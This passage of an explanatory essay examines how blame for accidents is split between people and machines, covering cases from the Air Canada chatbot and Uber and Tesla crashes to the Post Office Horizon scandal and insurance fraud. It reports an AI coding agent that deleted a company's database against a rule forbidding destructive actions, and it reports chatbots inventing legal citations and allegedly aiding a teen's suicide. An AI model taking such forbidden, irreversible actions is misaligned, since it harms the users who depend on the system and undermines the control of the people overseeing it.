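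The case is famous for the claim that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity, which is how the tribunal described the airline's argument. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and the tribunal wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot responsible for itself. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024) reproduces the passage. Several lawyers' commentaries then attributed the entity theory directly to Air Canada. The tribunal's reading seems fair, since a company that disclaims its chatbot's statements leaves nobody else to answer for them. But it makes the airline sound more determined than it probably was. An employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody offered evidence about what the chatbot was or who had built it (Lenczner Slaght, 2024).

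Air Canada would have saved a few hundred dollars if its argument had worked, and much more if the case had set a precedent. The airline didn't need to lie, because both sides agreed on what the chatbot had written. It tried to shift blame through a weak legal theory, which nobody could have exposed by checking a log and which the tribunal needed only to reject.

Lawyers who cite court decisions invented by an AI tool make a similar excuse but are less likely to escape liability. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The one who did the research said he hadn't realised it could invent cases, which was believable because ChatGPT had been released only months earlier. But when the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted more text written by ChatGPT. Judge Kevin Castel held that using a reliable AI tool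 for assistance was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He found that both had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 fine on them and their firm.

Castel also objected to one lawyer's claim that ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research, because the lawyer had done no other meaningful research. The lawyer had made an honest mistake about the software, but he then gave a slanted account of his own work.

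Courts have seen many such filings since. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about them, which had several hundred entries by late 2025. Blaming the tool rarely removes the lawyer's responsibility, because whoever signs a brief has to check it. It can still help the lawyer get a milder penalty, because courts usually punish carelessness less than deceit. Most of these lawyers probably were careless, since knowingly citing a fake case makes little sense when an opponent can look it up in minutes. Their statements after someone notices the fake citation are better evidence of intent than the citation itself.

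### A deleted database

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had been doing a routine task and had ignored a rule against taking destructive actions without permission. When he asked it to explain, the agent wrote, in what he called a "written confession", that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had decided to do so to fix a mismatch in login credentials.

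Crane stood to benefit from this explanation, because his customers had lost access to their bookings and might otherwise have blamed PocketOS. The confession also gave him the excuse that worked so well in Carro and Lagnado's hacking story, that the AI had chosen the harmful method itself. This doesn't make his account false, and he also said the incident was about an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, not about "one bad agent".

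The agent's confession is poor evidence for this, though. A language model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. If the agent had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, it might still have apologised in much the same words. A record of the instructions and commands would be better evidence, because it could show whether anyone had asked for the deletion and which credentials the agent had used. Somebody must also have given the agent those credentials or left them where it could find them, and the apology doesn't show who.

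Mallett's article relies on Crane's account and includes no reply from Anthropic or from Anysphere, the separate company that created Cursor. It also wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator, which unintentionally shifts some of the blame to the wrong firm. Crane's early statements were also too pessimistic. He said that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later. He was probably reporting what he believed during an emergency.

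### The outages of November 2026

Within five days in November 2026, Microsoft's email and messaging services failed worldwide, US regulators grounded flights across the country, and JPMorgan Chase's systems broke down for hours. On the last evening, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," meaning "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. According to *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026), his source was a technology industry contact he would not name. The contact theorized that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents unrelated.

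None of the organisations blamed AI at first. The Federal Aviation Administration said a flood of data had destabilised old air traffic control equipment. Microsoft cited heavy traffic, reduced capacity and a bug introduced in July, and ruled out AI agents. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to a release the bank had rolled out that day. The AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that the public was getting "full candor" and said he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact, but his intuition isn't evidence either.

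Two days after the interview, reports emerged that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose internal network had also failed, had given Congress a different explanation, blaming rushed software patches. AI tools were finding security flaws so quickly that staff had to patch them faster than they could test the patches. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

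On this account, AI was only a weak cause of the outages, like the snow on the Tesla owner's driveway. It created the conditions, but people decided what to install and when. Tangermann (2026) emphasizes the AI in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, whereas an executive Forlini interviewed called it "a failure of implementation". Another expert she quotes thinks some disruption is unavoidable while companies clear the backlog, just as a city has to close a cracked bridge to repair it.

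The banks benefit from an explanation that involves AI, because "we had to patch flaws that AI had exposed" sounds better than "we installed an update without testing it properly", though both could describe the same release. Mullin had less to gain from his theory, and he presented it as a belief he had picked up from someone else. By the next day he was talking about new technology on top of very old computer systems. There is no public evidence that he or the banks said anything they knew to be false. The patch theory also doesn't obviously explain the grounded flights or Microsoft's outage, which the organisations attributed to other causes. Chase's own records should show whether that Monday's release was a security patch, who approved it and how long they had to test it.

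## Makers and deployers that blame the person

A company that makes or runs a machine usually loses more if people distrust the machine than if they distrust one of its users. It can often point to a real human error, because someone was supposed to be monitoring the machine. The company gives a biased account if it presents that error as the only cause or withholds evidence of other causes.

### The safety driver in Tempe

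On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

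The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reported. The software then kept changing how it classified her:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
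| 2.6 | Classified it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified it as unknown and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian, and Uber had not designed the braking to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms, and it relied on the driver in an emergency. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched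 on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

Vasquez was looking down for about a third of the trip and looked up roughly a second before the impact. Police said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers replied that she was only listening to it and had been reading work messages on a second phone. The NTSB instead found that her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip.

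Blaming Vasquez was partly justified. Watching the road was her main job, and she had several seconds in which an attentive driver could have braked. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had made the task harder a few months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one. Supervisors also rarely checked the footage from the cameras pointed at drivers. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

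The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by a company that had not put safety first. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that the board still found, by a 3–0 vote, that the *probable cause* was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. A commentary by Visual Expert calls this finding highly surprising, given what the board accepted about Uber. Under the causal test that Porter and colleagues use, there is no reason to rank the driver's inattention above the company's decisions, because both were necessary for the crash. But a single probable cause is much simpler to put in a headline than a list of contributing factors.

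Tempe's police chief, who gave the earliest official account, blamed neither Uber nor the driver. The day after the crash, she told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber was probably not at fault and that the collision would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The chief had seen the car's video but could not have known what the software had detected. Her department later concluded that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

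In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced, with little explanation, that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The NTSB published its findings about the company eight months later. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

It is probably easier to convict someone who was looking at a phone than to prove that any one manager was criminally negligent when several managers each made a small part of the decision. Uber settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. A quick settlement is often good for a grieving family, but this one meant that no civil jury divided the fault between Uber and its driver.

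### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury divided the fault for a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to supervise. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee pressed the accelerator to go 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

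McGee told the emergency operator that night, "I wasn't looking," and told police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. He did not try to blame the car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) recounts that he later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. Both statements can be sincere, since a driver can know that he is supposed to watch the road and still trust the car to prevent a crash if he doesn't.

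Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, and much of the evidence supported this. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, with full attention. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have crashed the same way without Autopilot, as other drivers had at that junction.

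The plaintiffs (Angulo and Benavides Leon's family) replied that Tesla had known how people like McGee drove. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads its own manual excluded, including this one. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond to the recommendation, and argued in court that another agency, NHTSA, had rejected it.

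A warning in a manual costs the maker almost nothing, whereas a restriction in the software may annoy customers and reduce sales. A maker that relies on the warning alone keeps those sales and can still say after a crash that the driver broke the rules. By the twenty-third lockout, Tesla had good evidence that the warnings weren't changing this driver's behaviour, though it may have sincerely thought that drivers should decide for themselves where to use Autopilot.

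In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its risks. Bloom wrote that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also noted that drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

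McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the jury could assign him fault without making him pay any more. In August 2025 it assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million of the approximately $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

So the jury agreed with Tesla that McGee was mainly to blame, but rejected its claim that he was *solely* to blame. It still gave Tesla about twice the share of fault that Avery's participants gave the company in the handover stories, though the jury had also heard three weeks of evidence about what Tesla had known.

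### The missing crash data

Some of that evidence nearly didn't reach the jury. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data from its cameras and other systems. The car then marked its copy for deletion, a standard step in Teslas. The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched and had no snapshot, and in May 2024 it told the court that it had already produced all the data it had.

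That summer the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as "greentheonly", who had years of experience with Tesla's hardware. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how he opened a copy of the memory on his laptop. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot right after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

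The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. They cited a Tesla software engineer's testimony that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's central database. In 2019, a Tesla technician told a police investigator that the data the investigator had brought in was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it.

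Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. It had searched its index for the two identification numbers that normally accompany a snapshot, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

Bloom reviewed the depositions and found too little evidence of intent. She described a "negligent failure" to find and produce the data in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She refused to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it or declaring Autopilot defective, partly because the plaintiffs had everything they needed three months before trial. Instead, she ordered Tesla to reimburse their costs of recovering and testing the data.

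Some coverage went further than the judge. Electrek (2025) described years of "deception and misdirection" by Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* later stated that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025, but Bloom's order dates from April and rejects that accusation. The article seems to have confused it with an order in another fatal crash case. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reported that a Florida state judge in that case sanctioned Tesla in October for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing. Electrek's mistake was probably honest, but it put blame on Tesla that the evidence in this case did not support.

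Even an honest failure to find data can work in a maker's favour. The plaintiffs had to pay lawyers and experts for more than a year to see a file that Tesla already had, and many victims would have settled or given up. In the combine model, this expense raises the cost of a check, which makes more false accounts worth giving. Reimbursement helps only the victims who could afford to keep going. If repayment is the usual penalty, a maker has little financial reason to search harder next time.

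Once the plaintiffs had the data, both sides said it helped them. The car's system had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds of travel. The plaintiffs also claimed that other data put the radar's first detection at more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds. If McGee had looked up, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds. Tesla could therefore argue that he had far more time than the car did, while the plaintiffs could argue that the car had detected the obstacle and planned a path straight through it without sounding an alarm or braking.

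Smith told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" such helpful evidence. This is less convincing because Tesla said it only after the plaintiffs had recovered the data, when it could fit its argument to what the video showed.

### Tesla's appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One of its main arguments was that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs faulted the Model S for lacking three features: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs had not identified any car with all three. This is a serious objection because, under Florida law, courts judge a design by what was known when the product was made. It is weakest on the limits on where drivers could use Autopilot,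 because Tesla's manual already stated where they should use it.

Tesla also warned that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. If makers have to pay for the harm those few cause, they may leave the feature out. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop for nonexistent threats and cause rear-end collisions. This is a good reason not to require every conceivable feature, but it has less bearing on whether Tesla should have kept giving Autopilot back to a driver it had locked out 23 times.

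The complaint about the data dispute is one of Tesla's better arguments. Bloom had found no bad faith and ruled that the jury could not use the dispute to justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts, who was not on the jury, later told the press that she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, they punished Tesla for a cover-up that the judge had not found.

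Tesla made a similar objection to statements by Elon Musk. Two days before the crash, Musk had suggested that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. No evidence shows that McGee heard any of Musk's statements, and McGee said they had no effect on his decision to buy the car. The statements are therefore poor evidence of what misled him, though they may show what an ordinary buyer would have expected.

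On punitive damages, Tesla relies on *Banner*, another case over a fatal crash in 2019. A Florida appeals court barred punitive damages there because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury, according to Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. Tesla argued that the facts were essentially the same. If the court disagreed, Tesla had several fallback requests:

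| Result | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages at three times compensatory, Florida's cap as Tesla reads it | $43 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages equal to compensatory | $43 million | $43 million | $85 million |
| The same, with lower compensatory damages | $23 million | $23 million | $46 million |

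Before the trial, Tesla turned down the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). Only the last outcome in the table would have cost it less. Tesla had done well with the same defence before, winning two trials over alleged design flaws and settling at least four other cases, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. It may have valued another win more than the money, because a settlement does not establish that the driver was to blame.

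In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the company's share of the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation and that Bloom should have applied Florida's cap. Electrek noted that about three weeks earlier, the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a group tied to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. Electrek called the timing suggestive "and nothing more", since the firm has many other clients.

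Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also points out that the jury punished Tesla despite finding the driver primarily responsible. Those two decisions are consistent, because a party with a third of the fault can still have behaved very badly. The appeals court has to decide whether Tesla did. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

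Tesla has settled another case less than two months before trial. In 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck that was blocking a California highway with its lights flashing, and the driver died. Vehicle data reportedly indicated that he generally kept a hand on the wheel, but that doesn't establish that he was watching the road. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*. The settlement terms are secret, and no jury will decide how to divide the fault.

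### The Post Office and Horizon

McGee and Vasquez both made mistakes, but the British Post Office blamed hundreds of people for losses that in many cases had never happened.

From 1999, the Post Office gave its branches an accounting system called Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to count their cash and stock and compare them with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed more money than they had, the Post Office generally made them pay the difference.

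A Horizon fault that surfaced in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015 made a branch appear short of cash when no money was missing. Someone entered a cash delivery of £8,000 and kept pressing Enter because the screen did not clear. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A sub-postmaster who couldn't explain a shortfall could pay it, dispute it or sign accounts that said the money was there. Some signed because they needed to open the next morning and hoped the error would correct itself. Prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting as well as theft, and many people pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a trial for theft. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself.

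A change in English law made these cases easier for prosecutors to win. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors who used computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

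The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a machine. But a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to overcome it, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Because a single unexplained shortfall suggests theft or carelessness, the best evidence of a software fault available to sub-postmasters would have been the hundreds of similar shortfalls that others had. Many sub-postmasters recall staff on the Horizon helpline telling them that nobody else had this problem, which cut them off from that evidence.

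Even a very reliable system could have produced those hundreds. Suppose a network has 12,000 branches and software errors cause a false shortfall in one branch in a thousand each month, or 144 a year. If real thefts are about as common, half of the accused are innocent, although the software works 99.9% of the time. As with the self-steering combine, a low failure rate is little evidence of who caused the losses that do occur.

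Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would dissuade others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". He may have believed she was guilty, but the Post Office then used her conviction, which rested partly on the presumption, as further proof that Horizon worked.

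In July 2013, a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it had not disclosed bugs he knew about, which made ignorance a much weaker excuse. Prosecutions based on Horizon largely stopped after that, but the Post Office kept defending the system in public and in court. In 2019, a High Court judge ruled for 555 claimants, finding that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and comparing the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

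In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and called the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. It upheld three others because those cases had not depended on Horizon's figures. So some sub-postmasters had probably stolen money, but the Post Office had made it harder to tell which ones by prosecuting so many people on unreliable evidence. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once because reviewing each case would have taken years. It accepted that this would clear some guilty people.

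The 2024 act that cleared the sub-postmasters did not change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. From January to April 2025 the Ministry of Justice consulted on how to change it for criminal cases, but the consultation did not itself change the law. The difficulty is to let defendants challenge complex software without forcing prosecutors to prove that every phone and breath-testing device works.

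### Terms of use and human reviewers

Makers of chatbots can use terms of service much as Tesla used its manual. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In its answer, filed in November, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. It said that its terms require minors to have a parent's permission, and forbid users to get around safety measures or to discuss self-harm for the purpose of carrying it out. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he used it.

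The last two points concern what caused his death, and a court has to weigh them against the full conversations. The argument from the terms is much weaker. A rule against seeking help with suicide is least likely to restrain somebody who is suicidal, and a company that writes such a rule evidently foresees that people will try. According to the parents, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI, like Tesla after McGee's lockouts, had a record showing that its rule was not working.

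It can still be fair to blame a user for breaking the terms of use. Someone who deliberately defeats several safeguards to commit fraud has far more control over the result than the maker does. Even then, the terms add little, because that person would be to blame without them.

Deployers can also point to a human who approves the software's recommendations. UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, including families of patients who have since died, allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that physicians decide each claim under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of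 the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed, partly because the insurer had told patients in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The plaintiffs' most quoted figure is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, the figure would cover about two and leave out the other 998. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the plaintiffs are blaming the machine with a slanted statistic, and the true error rate could be far lower.

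UnitedHealth's defence depends on whether its reviewers were free to disagree with the tool. The health news site STAT found in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Physicians may have signed every denial, as the company says, but an employee who must stay that close to the estimate has little room for judgment. The share of estimates that reviewers overruled, and what happened to the staff who overruled them most often, would be better evidence of who decided than the physicians' signatures are.

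## What insurance fraud shows about false accounts

Lawsuits and scandals reveal only the accounts that somebody had the money or stubbornness to contest, so they are poor evidence of how often people misdescribe accidents or how much temptation affects what they say. Insurers have better evidence in the steady stream of reports they receive about events they did not see. Their files rarely show who lied, but researchers can compare customers who had a lot to gain from lying with customers who had little.

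### Invented and inflated losses

A car owner who wants money from his insurer can hide the car and report it stolen. He can also add an old dent to the repair bill after a real accident, which economists call build-up. Dionne's *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud* (2012), a survey of this research, counts both as insurance fraud and notes that fraud in this sense is not necessarily a crime.

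The difference matters because the same contract can discourage one and encourage the other. Many policies have a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer has to bear. A large deductible gives him a reason to inflate a genuine claim and win the money back. It also makes an invented theft less profitable, as Dionne and Wang (2011) point out in *Does Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Theft Insurance Fluctuate with the Business Cycle?*

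Every fraud rate is an estimate, because undetected fraud can't be counted. The Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts has investigated more than 18,550 cases and referred 4,170 of them, or about 22%, for prosecution. The rest are an unknown mix of honest claims and lies the bureau could not prove. With twice as many investigators, it would probably investigate and refer more cases even if customers were just as honest. Dionne and Wang estimate that fraud made up about 5% of car theft claims in Taiwan, or roughly $5 million in 2008.

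Dionne's survey cites a finding by Caron and Dionne that insurers detect only 33% of fraud when they audit. At that rate, if an insurer audited every claim and found 2% to be false, the true share of false claims would be about 6%. But the 33% is uncertain, since nobody can be sure how much fraud an audit missed.

### Car thefts in the twenty-third month

Some of the best evidence of invented losses comes from an optional extra that insurers in Quebec sold with cover for new cars. An ordinary policy pays what a stolen car was worth at the time of the theft. With the extra, the insurer replaced the car with a new one, usually if the theft happened in the first two years. An owner with two-year cover would get a new car if his was stolen in the twenty-third month, but only the value of the used one if it was stolen two months later. In 1992 a director in the Montreal police called the extra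 an invitation to get one's vehicle replaced at about the two-year mark.

Bujold, Dionne and Gagné (1997), in *Assurance valeur à neuf et vols d'automobiles*, tested this suspicion on 130,851 policies. They reasoned that a thief doesn't know what is in the owner's policy, so the extra should not affect how often cars are stolen. But theft claims became more likely as the extra neared its end. They could not tell whether owners were lying or had become careless with cars they would have been glad to lose. The two can also overlap, as when an owner leaves the doors unlocked and the keys inside, hoping the car will be stolen.

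In 2002 Dionne and Gagné found a way to separate these explanations, by comparing thefts of whole cars with partial thefts. A careless owner should suffer more of both, whereas faking a partial theft earns too little to be worth the trouble. Each explanation therefore predicts a different pattern among owners with the extra:

| Explanation | Partial thefts | Thefts of the whole car |
|---|---|---|
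| Owners at high risk of theft buy the extra | More throughout | More throughout |
| The extra makes owners careless | More, especially near the end | More, especially near the end |
| Owners invent thefts | No difference | More, but only near the end |

The results fit the last row. The argument assumes that the same precautions prevent both kinds of theft. If owners let a subscription to a vehicle-tracking service lapse in the second year, more whole cars might be stolen without any owner lying. But it would be a strange coincidence if that happened mainly in the last months of the extra.

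Dionne and Wang repeated the test on policies that Taiwan's largest property and liability insurer wrote between 2000 and 2007. The extra coverage lasted one year, and claims for whole cars rose during that year while claims for partial thefts did not. On policies without a deductible, whole-car claims were more common in the early months. The payout on those policies fell faster than the car's market price, so anyone who meant to cheat gained most by cheating early. Bad luck cannot explain why the timing reversed between the two kinds of policy.

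Both patterns were stronger in recessions. This was not predictable from theory alone, because people who have lost income need the money more but may also be less willing to risk being caught.

Timing is much weaker evidence against any one person. Suppose honest owners lose ten cars in every month of the contract, and dishonest owners add four false claims in the last month. Ten of the 14 people who claim in that month are telling the truth. ChAD's *The Mallet Affair* (2018) describes a Quebec insurer that refused to pay for a vehicle that burned at a rest stop. The insurer accused the owner of setting the fire, arguing among other things that his replacement cover was about to expire and that he had tried and failed to sell the vehicle. Many honest owners are in the same position.

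### Losses that are hard to see

An earlier study of inflated claims, by Dionne and Gagné (2001), compared drivers who had a $500 deductible with drivers who had a $250 one. When there were no witnesses outside the car, those with the higher deductible reported losses 24.6% to 31.8% higher. On the average claim of $2,553, that is $628 to $812, far more than the extra $250 in deductible, so people who padded their claims apparently wanted a profit as well as their deductible back.

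Any other differences between people who choose large and small deductibles, such as the cars they drive, should also have shown up in accidents that were more likely to have witnesses, but the deductible made no significant difference there. The $628 to $812 is an average over everyone in the group, so either padding was common or a few people padded their claims by a lot. If only one driver in four padded a claim, each of them added about $2,500 to $3,200, which would roughly double a typical bill.

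Injuries vary in the same way, because a doctor can see a broken arm on an X-ray but has to take the patient's word for much back pain. Dionne's survey describes a 1991 study by Dionne and St-Michel, which found that when Quebec's workers' compensation became more generous, workers with hard-to-diagnose injuries stayed off work longer, while those with easily diagnosed ones did not. The workers had not chosen their level of cover, so the difference cannot be explained by people who expected long absences buying more of it. Not all of the extra time off was dishonest, however. Someone with real back pain may go back to work early only because he needs the money, and rest longer once he can afford to.

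Insurers respond to this uncertainty by paying less. Crocker and Tennyson, whose theory of underpayment came up in connection with the combine, tested it on about 13,000 American car injury claims from 1987. Hays (2002) summarised the results in *Study: Auto Insurers Underpay On Claims*:

| Type of claim | Paid per extra dollar of loss claimed |
|---|---|
| Sprains | 71 cents |
| Other injuries, such as fractures and burns | 78 cents |
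| Claims that include lost wages | 71 cents |
| Claims without lost wages | 80 cents |

A lawyer for the American Insurance Association denied that insurers had a conscious strategy of underpaying, and said they compensated serious injuries generously. We can't tell from the payments whether insurers had such a strategy, because adjusters who simply distrusted sprain claims would produce the same figures as a company that had calculated the best deterrent.

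For an additional $10,000 of losses, an honest person with a sprain gets $700 less than one with a fracture. Crocker compared this to charging all 24-year-old men a high premium even though some of them drive well. That comparison makes the insurers look fairer than they were, because a young man sees his premium before he buys and can shop around, whereas these claimants were seeking money from the other driver's insurer, which they had not chosen.

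### What checks achieve

*The Economics of Insurance Fraud Investigation* examines car injury claims in Massachusetts for which insurers could order a medical examination by an independent doctor. Net savings from the examinations were up to 8% of total costs. Insurers probably ordered more examinations than is optimal in theory, and could have saved more by first scoring claims for suspicion and then focusing on the most suspicious ones.

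An examination can save money without deterring fraud. It may expose a lie, or an injured person may drop an honest claim because he dreads the appointment. Deterrence stops people from making false claims in the first place, and claims that are never made are much harder to count. The Massachusetts fraud bureau reports that injury claims fell from 70 to 38 per 100 accidents in the nineteen years after it began a programme of local fraud investigations. Deterrence may well explain some of this large drop, but cars also became safer over those years, and the bureau has an interest in crediting its own work.

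If audits really catch only a third of lies, they may deter very little. In the combine example, even if the insurer checked every claim, the penalty would have to exceed $160,000, twice the loss, to make honesty cheaper for the contractor.

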